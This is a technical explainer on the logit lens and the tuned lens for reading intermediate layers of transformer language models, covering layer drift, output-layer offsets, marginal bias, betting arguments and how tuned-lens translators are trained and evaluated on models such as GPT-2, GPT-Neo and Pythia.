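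The μ term is again constant across contexts and is identical to a mean shift of R·μ − μ. The δ term assigns the information about this context to the wrong tokens, which differ from context to context. When μ is zero, only the δ term remains, and the lens is wrong without favouring any token overall. A fixed set of favoured tokens therefore suggests a shifted mean or an outlier more than a rotation. A lens may still be reading the wrong directions even if its readings look varied.

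Belrose and colleagues looked for changes of this kind in Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance matrices of its layers. The entry in row i and column j of a covariance matrix records how dimensions i and j vary together across contexts. To compare the matrices A and B of two layers, they used the Frobenius cosine similarity:

similarity(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / ( ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ )

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum over all i and j of A_ij·B_ij, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. The formula gives the cosine between the two matrices, with each treated as one long list of numbers. Dividing by the norms removes any difference in overall size, and the means have no effect because computing a covariance subtracts them.

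Two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the covariance from there on. This can badly distort the comparison between layers. Suppose one layer has variances of 10,000, 1 and 0 in three uncorrelated dimensions, and another has 10,000, 0 and 1. Their similarity is almost exactly 1, even though the second and third dimensions have swapped variances. Without the outlier, the variances are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the similarity is 0.

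Belrose and colleagues found that, after they removed the two dimensions, the covariances of hidden states became gradually less similar as the number of layers between them increased. They also report that the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer. This is a problem for the logit lens, which decodes every layer as if it were the final one.

Two layers can have a covariance similarity of 1 and still need quite different decoding. For example, reversing the sign of every hidden state would leave the covariance unchanged but reverse the state's contribution to every logit. Stretching some dimensions more than others, however, lowers the similarity without any rotation, so the smooth drift in Pythia 12B may combine uneven scaling with true changes of direction.

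A second experiment tested more directly whether two layers can be decoded in the same way. Belrose and colleagues took the tuned lens's translator (its trained affine map) for one layer, applied it to another layer's hidden states, and measured the increase in cross-entropy loss, which they call the transfer penalty. The penalty was low overall, especially between nearby layers, so layers share at least part of their encoding.

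Pairs of layers with more similar covariances tended to have lower transfer penalties, with a Spearman correlation of −0.78 between similarity and penalty. (A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so −1 would mean that a more similar pair always had a lower penalty.) Covariance drift is therefore associated with worse decoding, but the correlation does not show that drift is the cause. Neighbouring layers resemble each other in many ways, and distance between layers alone would tend to raise the penalty and lower the similarity.

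The penalty also depends on which of the two layers the translator comes from, which a symmetric measure like covariance similarity cannot capture. Moving a translator from a layer with the two outlier dimensions (layer 5 or later) to one without them incurs a larger penalty than the reverse. Belrose and colleagues do not explain this. The translator may have learned to subtract the outliers' large contribution, and may keep subtracting it in layers that lack the outliers.

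How much of the drift is a change of direction remains unsettled. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses a reduced translator that multiplies each dimension by its own factor and adds an offset to it:

T(h) = (1 + δ) ⊙ h + b

In this formula, δ and b are learned vectors with one entry per dimension, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so the map cannot perform rotations. Its designers justify this restriction by saying that the mismatch between layers comes mainly from differences in scale and offset. If they are right, a shifted mean and uneven scaling cause most of the error in lens readings. The transfer penalties in Pythia 12B can't show whether this is true, because a full translator corrects the mean, scale and direction together.

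### The offset in the final normalisation

Drift explains why a layer's readings favour certain tokens, but not which tokens they favour. The offset b in the final LayerNorm also affects which token comes first, independently of drift. It adds W_U·b to the logits of every reading, whatever the hidden state or layer. This term dropped out of the comparison between lens and model above because both include it.

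In GPT-2, this contribution favours frequent words. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) multiplied the offset by each token's output vector and compared the results with the tokens' frequencies in GPT-2's training corpus. They also averaged the model's predictions over 5,000 sequences of web text, with and without the offset, and measured each average's KL divergence from the unigram distribution, which gives each token's frequency regardless of context.

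| GPT-2 model | Correlation of W_U·b with frequency | Divergence with offset | Divergence without offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Medium | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Large | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| XL | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without the offset, GPT-2 Small gives rare tokens too much probability and frequent ones too little. In the two largest models, the offset still points towards frequent tokens, but removing it barely changes the average prediction. Their hidden states must therefore contain most of the frequency information by the last layer.

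The same pattern appears in text the models write. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed the offset, GPT-2 Small's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts real text) rose from 19.4 to 65.9, and its output filled with proper nouns. GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose only from 11.4 to 12.1. The offset also changes with the training data. After they trained GPT-2 Small further on abstracts of machine learning papers, the offset's correlation with word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

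At the last layer, adding the offset is correct because the model learned it together with the states that arrive there. At earlier layers, the offset can largely determine which token ranks first. Suppose it puts a comma 3 logits ahead of some rare token. If an early state produces differences of only about 1 logit between tokens, the comma will almost always rank above the rare token. At a late layer that produces differences of 10, the offset matters only when the tokens' scores are otherwise close. A comma at layer 2 may therefore reflect the output step rather than layer 2.

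*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* measures this effect at layer 0 of GPT-2 Small. Over 60 prompts, it records where the logit lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The median rank was 43 out of a vocabulary of 50,257, but it worsened to 910 when the offset was removed. The offset's logits had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency, so much of the lens's apparent accuracy at layer 0 came from ranking common tokens highly. Rank 910 is still within the top 2% of the vocabulary, so the state may also contain some real information about the prediction. This is one small test on one small model, but it agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found at the output.

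The offset may also help explain "Garland". *interpreting GPT* describes the activations in its grids as block outputs taken after layer normalisation but before the learned scale and offset. If its decoding also left out the offset, those grids lacked a push towards frequent tokens that a standard logit lens includes. Applying "the logit lens" to the same layer of GPT-2 can therefore produce commas with the offset and odd names without it.

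Removing the offset is a useful way to check whether the lens favours a token because of the output step or the hidden states. If the lens stops favouring the token, the output step was the cause; otherwise, it was the hidden states. Removing the offset permanently is less attractive, because the lens would no longer reproduce the model's real output at the last layer.

Many newer models have no offset to remove. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined eight models in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. Only Pythia 12B, OPT-13B and a 12-billion-parameter Stable LM have an offset. The other five, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, use RMSNorm without one. In these models, a fixed preference for certain tokens in the readings has to come from the hidden states.

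### When later layers supply the frequent tokens

Macocco and colleagues also found a mechanism that disfavours frequent tokens in early readings. They ran the eight models on 50,000 Wikipedia passages and looked for dimensions that have extreme values at the last layer for at least half of the passages. Pythia 12B has 36 such dimensions out of 5,120. These dimensions differ from massive activations, which occur only at particular tokens.

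In Pythia 12B these dimensions promote common words. When Macocco and colleagues set them to zero, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, and the number of different tokens it predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116. When they instead set all the other dimensions to zero, the model predicted only 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

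The push from the outlier dimensions barely depends on the context. Macocco and colleagues examined passages in which the model correctly predicts "States" instead of "the". Even there, the outlier dimensions add about 5 to the logit of "the", and an advantage of that size multiplies the odds by about 150. The model predicts "States" only because the remaining dimensions favour it more strongly.

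Most of these dimensions are not outliers at earlier layers, so an early hidden state lacks much of the boost for "the" that the final state has. In the derivation above, this means that m points towards frequent tokens, so the lens on an early layer underrates them and overrates the rest. This would fit the rare tokens in logit-lens readings of Pythia. Macocco and colleagues did not apply the lens to early layers, so the effect on lens readings is inferred from their measurements.

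In Pythia, the effect is probably only partial. Some of the boost seems to come from the final LayerNorm, whose offset is unusually large in 39 dimensions, 20 of which are among the 36 outlier dimensions. The logit lens applies the same LayerNorm at every layer, so it keeps this part of the boost. The rest seems to come from the last layer's feed-forward block, which the lens skips. For Llama-3-8B, Macocco and colleagues found signs of a boost only in the feed-forward block, so a lens on an early layer of that model would lose all of it.

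Three of the eight models do not follow this pattern. Gemma 2 and OPT-13B lose almost no accuracy without their outlier dimensions, whose contributions to the logits roughly cancel. With only those dimensions, OPT-13B predicts "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 encyclopaedia passages. The Stable LM model loses a lot of accuracy without its outlier dimensions, but it predicts fewer different tokens rather than more.

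### GPT-Neo

GPT-Neo, a family of GPT-3-style models from the research group EleutherAI, is the best-known case of the logit lens failing. Like GPT-2, it ties its embeddings and ends with a LayerNorm that has an offset. The early readings in GPT-2 are often plausible guesses, but in the smallest GPT-Neo (125 million parameters) the lens returns extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. The lens works somewhat better on larger GPT-Neo models.

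nostalgebraist tried to rescue the method in 2021 by keeping the last layer, as Belrose and colleagues recount. The extended lens runs an early state through the final layer's update F_L before decoding it:

ExtendedLens(h(l)) = W_U · norm( h(l) + F_L(h(l)) )

nostalgebraist noted in an update to *interpreting GPT* that a variant decoder helps dramatically with some models. For GPT-Neo, it was only a partial success. Belrose and colleagues applied the extended lens to GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, using an excerpt from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer. It gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Even with the last layer in place, the model's average lens readings differ from its average output by 4 to 5 bits at most layers.

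The mean-shift formula suggests why keeping the last layer is only a partial repair. The missing average m is the sum of the average updates of all the layers after l, and keeping the last layer restores at most that layer's share. This helps if the last layer makes the largest correction, but it still omits the updates from the layers in between. The last layer also receives a state unlike those it received in training, so its update F_L(h(l)) may differ considerably from its usual update, and even its own share may be wrong.

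In the smallest GPT-Neo, a mean dominates from layer 0. Nearly all of the length of a typical token embedding comes from one component c that all the embeddings share. If we ignore normalisation and the position vector, the layer-0 logit of token y when the input token is x is e(x)·e(y). This is close to c·e(y), which does not depend on x. The lens therefore returns the token with the largest component along c for nearly every input, so GPT-Neo need not echo the current token at layer 0, even though its embeddings are tied.

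Neither c nor m necessarily favours common words. A drifting mean makes a layer favour the tokens with the largest values of −w(v)·m, and training produces an m that helps the later layers, regardless of how the logit lens decodes states that lack it. If the later layers usually raise the logits of frequent tokens, early readings will tend to contain rare ones. Early readings will tend towards commas and "the" if the later layers usually lower those logits, or if the final offset outweighs the drift. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo have the same kind of output step but differ in which tokens their early layers favour, so the architecture alone does not predict this.

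## Measuring the bias with average token probabilities

A grid of readings can show that a layer favours "the" or "Garland" in one passage, but not how strongly it favours them across ordinary text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues compare the average probability the lens gives each token with the average probability the model gives it.

### Calculating marginal bias

Let q(v|x) be the probability that the lens at some layer gives token v in context x, and let p(v|x) be the probability that the final layer gives it. The first step is to average both over every position in a corpus:

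q(v) = average over x of q(v|x)

p(v) = average over x of p(v|x)

These are the marginal distributions of the lens and the model. Each still adds up to one over the vocabulary, but neither depends on the context any more. Belrose and colleagues call the lens unbiased if q(v) = p(v) for every token. No real lens meets this exactly, so they measure how far it falls short:

marginal bias = D(p‖q) = sum over v of p(v) · log₂( p(v) / q(v) )

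Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and a corpus of two contexts:

| Context | Final layer (A, B) | Lens (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.85, 0.15 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |

The marginal bias uses only the bottom row. It is 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.1), or −0.42 + 1.16, which gives 0.74 bits.

Computing the divergence for each context before averaging gives a different quantity, the average per-context divergence. Here the divergences are 0.20 bits for context 1 and 1.51 bits for context 2, which average 0.86 bits. This average measures how wrong the lens typically is in a given context, whereas marginal bias measures how wrong its overall token frequencies are.

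Marginal bias also measures drift only indirectly. A shift in the mean adds a roughly constant error to the logits, but the measure averages probabilities, and the same logit error changes some probabilities much more than others. An extra 2 logits raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.88, but 0.999 only to 0.9999. Two layers with the same constant error can therefore have different marginal biases if one gives more confident readings.

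### The result for GPT-Neo

At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average lens reading diverges from the model's average output by 4 to 5 bits. This divergence is the lens's marginal bias. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens kept favouring some tokens over others until the very end of the network. For comparison, they computed the same divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B and got 0.0068 bits, some 600 to 700 times smaller.

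A lens would have a marginal bias of 4 to 5 bits if it put 94 to 97% of its average probability on junk tokens that the model almost never predicts, and divided the rest among the other tokens in exactly the right proportions. If the other tokens share a fraction ε of the probability, the bias of such a lens is log₂(1/ε), which is 4 bits when ε is 1/16 and 5 bits when ε is 1/32.

A lens can also have a bias of this size without favouring any particular tokens. A lens that gave every token the same probability would have a marginal bias of log₂(V) − H, where V is the vocabulary size and H is the entropy of the model's average output, a measure in bits of how evenly that output spreads over the vocabulary. For GPT-Neo, log₂(V) is 15.6. If H were 11 bits, the uniform lens would have a bias of 4.6 bits, which is within the range that Belrose and colleagues found. To distinguish a lens that strongly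 favours a few rare tokens from a uniform one, one has to look at which tokens contribute most to the sum, as well as the total.

The Pythia figure of 0.0068 bits is a useful comparison, but an easy one to match. Any well-trained model learns how often each token occurs, so the average outputs of two such models should be nearly the same. Pythia 12B has 75 times as many parameters as Pythia 160M and predicts text much better, but the figure reflects hardly any of this difference.

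### The betting argument

Belrose and colleagues argue that readings from a biased lens can't be interpreted as the beliefs of a rational agent that learns more at each layer. The change from a biased reading to the final output has a predictable direction, but new evidence is as a rule expected to leave a rational agent's beliefs unchanged on average, even though it may raise or lower them in a particular case. If you are 50% confident of rain but expect the next forecast to raise your confidence to 70% on average, you already have reason to be 70% confident.

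Predictable updates can also cost money. Suppose the lens's probabilities are prices, so that a ticket paying $1 if the next token is v costs q(v|x) dollars. In the two-token example, a ticket on B costs 10 cents on average. If the final layer's averages match the real text, B comes up half the time, and a bettor who buys one ticket at every position makes an average profit of 40 cents per ticket. The bettor can do this without reading the text, knowing only that the lens's average probability for B is too low. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the expected profit is unbounded, since the bettor can continue for as long as there is text.

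The argument assumes that the final layer is right on average, because the bets are settled by the actual next token, not the model's prediction. This is a mild assumption for a trained model, and GPT-2's average predictions are close to the unigram distribution, which supports it.

Belrose and colleagues describe this kind of exploitation as a Dutch book, but the term usually means something stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines it as a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss. The bettor against the lens can lose on any ticket and profits only in expectation. Even when the lens is biased, no set of bets at the prices of a single reading can guarantee a profit, because softmax probabilities always obey the axioms of probability, and prices that obey them rule out a sure loss.

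To guarantee a profit, the bettor would have to buy at one layer's prices and sell at another's. Philosophers have used bets at different times to defend the Reflection Principle, which says roughly that your present beliefs should match the ones you expect to hold later. According to *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, compelling counter-examples defeat that principle, so such bets can mislead us. For example, if you expect to be drunk at midnight and sure that you can drive safely, you shouldn't be sure of it now. There is reason to match an earlier state to an expected later one only if the later one is more reliable.

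Later layers of a language model usually give more accurate predictions than earlier ones, but not always. Belrose and colleagues gave models a classification task preceded by wrongly labelled examples. For most models and tasks, some intermediate layer, read with the tuned lens, classified more accurately than the final layer. A reading that differs predictably from the final output on prompts like these therefore isn't necessarily less accurate.

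### If a layer's state was never a belief

The argument compares the lens's readings with the beliefs of a rational agent, but a layer's hidden state may not be a belief. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that models trained only to predict text generally have no beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of such a model are defective only if they contribute to the wrong probabilities for the next token. A false representation that helps to predict the training text is therefore not defective. Hofweber and colleagues allow that a model fine-tuned for truthfulness may have beliefs. Even then, they think the norms for updating on evidence don't yet apply, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model.

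Transformers add a further complication because they receive no new evidence between layers, so every change in the reading from one layer to the next comes from computation. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) study reasoners in this position. For example, someone unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 can find out by calculation alone. The reasoners they construct learn to avoid predictable bias, in the sense that no efficient method can keep finding one in their forecasts (provided the long-run frequency of true statements converges). So it makes sense to ask for unpredictable updates even when they all come from computation. But the guarantee holds only in the long run and for a specially built algorithm. A transformer's layers have no such guarantee, since training rewards the model for its final output and not for the lens's readings at earlier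 layers.

These objections don't undermine the main conclusion. Belrose and colleagues claim that one can't interpret biased readings as a rational agent's changing beliefs, and this is trivially true if the states aren't beliefs. It doesn't follow that the model is irrational, because the bettor exploits prices that a researcher calculated by skipping layers and that the model never uses.

The definitions also yield a version of the argument that needs neither beliefs nor bets. Add a constant c(v) to the lens's logit for each token v, the same in every context, and ask how this changes the average per-context divergence from the final layer. Up to the choice of logarithm, the derivative with respect to c(v) is

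q(v) − p(v)

with q(v) recalculated as the constants change. The divergence is a convex function of the constants, so it has no false minima. It follows that the marginal bias is zero exactly when no set of constants would improve the lens. A positive marginal bias means that the readings are worse than they need to be, and that some fixed correction, applied without looking at the text, would bring them closer to the final output.

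*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, gives a popular explanation of the lens, in which a reading is what the model would choose if it had to commit to a prediction at that layer. This is correct by definition if committing means removing the remaining layers and running the output step. But if it means making the best guess that the layer's information allows, the explanation is wrong for a biased lens, because a fixed correction would give a better guess. *PatchLens* also warns that the lens is approximate and doesn't show what the model will say.

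### What averaging hides

Two lenses can have the same marginal bias even if one is far more accurate. The cases below are derived from the definitions, not from experiments on real models.

The KL divergence is convex, which means that averaging two sets of distributions before comparing them can only bring them closer together. Marginal bias is therefore a lower bound on the average per-context divergence. The difference between the two has an exact form:

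average per-context divergence = marginal bias + placement error

The placement error measures how differently the model and the lens distribute their total probability for each token v across contexts. It is the divergence between these two distributions, averaged over tokens with weights p(v). Marginal bias, by contrast, compares only the overall probability each token receives. In the two-token example, the 0.86 bits consist of 0.74 bits of marginal bias and 0.12 bits of placement error.

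A large marginal bias therefore shows that a layer's readings are far from the final output on average. At the layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B where the bias is 4 to 5 bits, the readings must differ from the final output by at least that much on average. A small bias doesn't show whether the readings are good, and a layer with a bias of 0.01 bits could have excellent or useless ones.

A lens that ignores the hidden state and always returns the unigram distribution would have a marginal bias close to zero, because a good model's average output is close to that distribution. Its average per-context divergence from the final output would be about H, the entropy of the unigram distribution, minus the average entropy of the model's individual predictions. If these entropies were 11 and 4 bits, the average divergence would be about 7 bits despite the near-zero marginal bias.

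A lens that only repeats the current token does just as well, because the current tokens in a text, taken together, are the same as the next tokens except for the text's first and last tokens. The lens could therefore have a low marginal bias on BLOOM and OPT-125M even though it reads out the input token.

The smallest example is a text that repeats a, b, c. Suppose the lens gives a probability of 0.9 to the current token and 0.05 to each of the other two, while the model gives 0.9 to the correct next token and 0.05 to each of the other two.

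| Current token | Lens (a, b, c) | Final layer (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 |
| b | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 |
| c | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Average | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The averages are identical, so the marginal bias is 0. But the divergence in each row is 0.9·log₂(0.9/0.05) + 0.05·log₂(0.05/0.9) + 0.05·log₂(1), or 3.54 bits, because at every position the lens gives probability 0.9 to a token that has probability 0.05 in the model's final output.

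The example also shows that a lens with no marginal bias can still be exploited, so the betting argument applies to more lenses than marginal bias can detect. A bettor who always buys tickets on b, whatever the context, breaks even on average. If the bettor instead buys b only when the current token is a, they pay 5 cents for each ticket and can sell it at the final layer's price of 90 cents, for a certain profit of 85 cents.

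### A stronger condition

The second bettor could have succeeded by looking only at the lens. Whenever it gives 0.9 to a, the final layer gives 0.9 to b. A stricter condition than equal averages would exclude this:

among all contexts with the same lens distribution, the average final distribution equals that lens distribution

A lens that meets this condition must also have zero marginal bias, because averaging over every group of contexts gives p(v) = q(v). The converse is false, as the repeating text shows. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the corresponding condition for a single probability, the martingale property, which requires the expected change to be zero whatever the starting belief.

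Garrabrant and colleagues relate the weaker and stronger conditions using a weighted average of the gap between a reasoner's probabilities and the truth. Weighting every case equally tests for average bias, which is the test Belrose and colleagues use. Counting only the cases where the reasoner gives a probability near, say, 80% tests calibration, since about 80% of those cases should turn out to be true. A lens that gives 0.9 to tokens with a final probability of 0.05 fails the calibration test.

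Even the stronger condition doesn't guarantee useful readings. Garrabrant and colleagues call calibration alone a weak property, since a reasoner can improve its record by assigning 80% probability to things it is sure of. The unigram lens meets the condition without doing this. It gives the same distribution in every context, so all the contexts fall into one group, whose average final distribution is close to the unigram distribution.

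To find out what a lens gets wrong, let r be the average final distribution among the contexts that share a given reading q. The average per-context divergence then splits into two parts:

average D(p‖q) = average D(r‖q) + average D(p‖r)

The first part is miscalibration, which is zero if the stronger condition holds. The second is information about the final prediction that is missing from the reading. For the lens that echoes the repeating text, all 3.54 bits are miscalibration, because relabelling a as b, b as c and c as a would make every reading correct. A lens that always gives each token 1/3 is perfectly calibrated, so its 1.02 bits of divergence are all missing information, which relabelling cannot supply.

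Real readings contain tens of thousands of probabilities and almost never repeat exactly, so a researcher has to test the condition more coarsely. He and colleagues use a regression:

change = β₁ · starting belief + β₀

The slope β₁ is their Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. They applied it to the written reasoning of language models, and another model judged how confident the text sounded. The slopes were mostly positive, which means the models tended to move further towards the view they started with. The paper uses "belief" loosely, to mean what the output expresses.

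The same regression works for a lens if the starting belief is the lens's probability for one chosen token and the change is the final layer's probability minus the lens's. For the echo of the repeating text, the slope is −1.5. The slope can't replace marginal bias, though, because it doesn't measure constant errors. If the final layer gave the chosen token 0.1 more probability than the lens in every context, the slope would be zero and the bias would all be in β₀.

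Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* supplies another test. A rational agent who changes her beliefs must on average become correspondingly more certain, so frequent large changes with no gain in certainty are suspicious. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test and the Martingale Score to language-model agents that plan experiments. For a lens, movement can be the sum of squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty can be one minus the sum of their squares. The two lenses for the repeating text then compare as follows:

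| Statistic | Lens that repeats the current token | Lens that always gives 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal bias | 0 | 0 |
| Average per-context divergence | 3.54 bits | 1.02 bits |
| Martingale slope | −1.5 | undefined (the reading never varies) |
| Movement | 1.45 | 0.48 |
| Reduction in uncertainty | 0 | 0.48 |

### What to report beside marginal bias

The most important companion to marginal bias is the average per-context divergence, since it includes the errors that averaging hides. Several other statistics help to identify the kind of error:

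- the same divergence for a lens that always returns the unigram distribution, as a baseline
- how often the lens's top token is the current token, and how many different top tokens it returns
- how often its top few tokens include the final layer's
- the entropy of its readings, and the rank and probability they give the token that the model goes on to predict
- the tokens that contribute most to the marginal bias, and the number of positions in the averages

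Published work already uses some of these measures. *LLM Microscope* (2025), which uses lens readings to predict whether a model's answer is correct, computes the entropy, the rank of the output token and the cross-entropy at each layer. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) measures per-context divergence and top-token overlap in protein language models. Across the model families it covers, overlap with the final prediction was often fairly high from the early layers, but divergence fell clearly only in later ones, so the two statistics give different impressions of how early the models settle on a prediction.

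Averaging over too few positions exaggerates marginal bias. With a single position, each average is just the distribution at that position, so the calculation gives the per-context divergence. In the repeating text, marginal bias is 3.54 bits when computed from one position and 0 when computed from three consecutive positions. Belrose and colleagues evaluated their lenses on 16.4 million tokens, so this effect is small in their results, but a marginal bias computed from a few prompts could consist largely of placement error.

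A corpus-wide figure can also miss a bias that matters for a particular comparison. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a control for this in a language model that receives images through an adapter. The test counts how often "dog" outscores "cat" in readings of the dog's part of six dog images, then subtracts how often it does so on the cat's part of six cat images. Under the logit lens, "dog" wrongly outscored "cat" on the cats until about layer 45. Without the cat images, this bias toward the word "dog" would have looked like recognition of dogs at those layers. Twelve images are a small sample, but anyone comparing two candidate words can run the same kind of control.

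## What the tuned lens corrects

The tuned lens replaces the logit lens's assumptions about later layers with a map learned from data. To build it, Belrose and colleagues first add back the average update that the logit lens leaves out, then correct for changes in scale and direction.

### An offset, then a matrix

The first step adds a learned vector b(l) to every hidden state at layer l before decoding it:

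LogitLens( h(l) + b(l) )

The vector is the same in every context, so it stands in for the average of what the later layers would have added, like the (2, 0) that corrected the readings in the "Garland" example. One could compute an offset by subtracting the mean early state from the mean final state. Belrose and colleagues instead learn the offset that predicts best, which may not equal the difference between the means.

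An offset can also cancel an outlier that has the same value at every position. It can't cancel one that appears only above the first token or above full stops, and it can't undo a rotation. The second step therefore multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix A(l):

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens( A(l)·h(l) + b(l) )

A layer's matrix and offset form its translator. The matrix can shrink an outlier dimension, stretch a weak one, or turn the whole state towards the directions that the unembedding matrix uses. *Tuned Lens*, FAR and EleutherAI's documentation for the software library, gives the same reason for the method, which is that hidden states may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer".

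After the translator, the tuned lens applies the model's own normalisation and unembedding. One could instead train a new unembedding matrix for each layer, but in Pythia 12B, with 5,120 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix would have roughly 257 million entries, against 26 million for A(l). Belrose and colleagues found that new unembedding matrices also needed more training and often gave worse predictions.

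### Training the translators

Training leaves the model itself unchanged. For each layer, it adjusts the translator to minimise

loss = average over contexts x of D( p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x) )

where p(·|x) is the final layer's distribution over the next token and q(·|x) is the tuned lens's. The target is the model's own prediction, whatever token the text actually contains next. If the model is confidently wrong, a perfect translator reproduces the mistake. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation.

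Each matrix starts as the identity and each offset as zero, so the tuned lens begins as an exact copy of the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues then train it by stochastic gradient descent with momentum for 250 steps, with a learning rate that falls linearly from 1.0. Each step uses 262,144 tokens, for a total of about 66 million. Where they could, they took the text from the validation set of the model's own pretraining data and kept a separate part for evaluation. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs.

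The outcome doesn't seem to depend much on this training recipe. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained new translators for Pythia on 100 million tokens of web text with a different optimiser. Their layer-by-layer profiles had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with those from the published translators. Translators also keep working after some changes to the model. Belrose and colleagues applied their LLaMA 13B translators to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. The divergence from the final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators trained on Vicuna itself on one dataset, and not significantly different on another.

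### Why the training reduces marginal bias

The loss is the average per-context divergence, and the marginal bias can never exceed it. If training reduces the loss at some layer to 1 bit, the marginal bias there is at most 1 bit on the same text.

There is also a more direct pressure. If the tuned lens could add a separate constant c(v) to each token's logit, training would continue until q(v) − p(v), the derivative of the loss with respect to that constant, was zero for every token. But the lens has no such constants. It has only the offset b(l), which changes all the logits together. If we again treat the final normalisation as division by a fixed number, the best offset satisfies

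sum over v of q(v)·w(v) = sum over v of p(v)·w(v)

where w(v) is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, as before. So the training equalises the average output vector under the two marginal distributions, and not the distributions themselves. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this amounts to 2,560 conditions, one per dimension, whereas an exact match of 50,257 probabilities requires 50,256.

Bias can remain even with the best learned offset. In a small example without normalisation, the state h is one-dimensional and three tokens have output vectors −1, 0 and 1. The final state is always 0, so the model gives each token probability 1/3. The early state is 2 in half the contexts and −2 in the other half, so the lens's average probabilities are 0.44, 0.12 and 0.44, a marginal bias of 0.23 bits. The average output vector is already 0 for both the lens and the model, and by symmetry any offset would make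 the loss worse. A learned matrix can remove the bias completely by multiplying the early state by 0.

When the matrix A(l) is optimal, the lens's remaining error in the output vector is also uncorrelated with every entry of the hidden state. No linear rule based on the state could then predict the direction of the error, which is a limited kind of calibration. This doesn't guarantee equal marginal distributions either, and after 250 steps of training, none of these conditions has to hold exactly.

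### How much the readings improve

Belrose and colleagues report that the tuned lens has significantly lower marginal bias than the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B. They kept the model's last layer in place for both lenses, so the improvement is in addition to nostalgebraist's repair. The tuned lens also does better in their example grid, where it gives interpretable predictions well below layer 21, the first layer where the logit lens does.

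The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every family that Belrose and colleagues tested: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. In BLOOM 560M, this held whether or not they kept the last layer. Its readings also varied less between independently trained models than the logit lens's.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) gives exact figures for GPT-2 Small. Balogh applied both lenses to 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text (WikiText-103) and recorded how often the top token was correct. "Correct" must mean that it matched the actual next token in the text, because agreement with the model's own output would be 100% at the last layer.

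| Reading taken after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 (the first) | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Layer 11 (the last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

After the first layer, the tuned lens is correct 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the logit lens. This difference need not mean that the tuned lens extracts much information about the context, since a lens can be correct some of the time by predicting common words. The tuned lens's advantage in percentage points is largest at layer 6 and disappears at the last layer, where there is nothing left to correct.

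Balogh also recorded the layer at which each token first became the tuned lens's top reading. This never happened for 53% of tokens. It happened for the other 47%, but the model's final prediction was correct for only 39%, so for at least 8% of tokens an earlier reading was correct and the final prediction was wrong.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a larger gain in the middle of the network, where decoding accuracy rose from 0.05–0.08 with the raw lens to 0.30–0.36 with a learned one.

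The gain does not extend to every kind of input. *LatentLens* (2026) trained translators for language models that receive images as a series of visual tokens, and measured how often the readings at those tokens were interpretable. The tuned lens raised this rate by 1.8 percentage points in one of four models and lowered it in the other three. In the model where the logit lens already worked best, the tuned lens helped at early layers but lowered the rate by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31. The translators may have been undertrained, since training used about 1.15 million visual tokens, less than a fiftieth of the tokens in the original recipe. The training target may also be a poor one at these positions, because the "next token" after an image patch is usually another patch, for which the vocabulary has no word.

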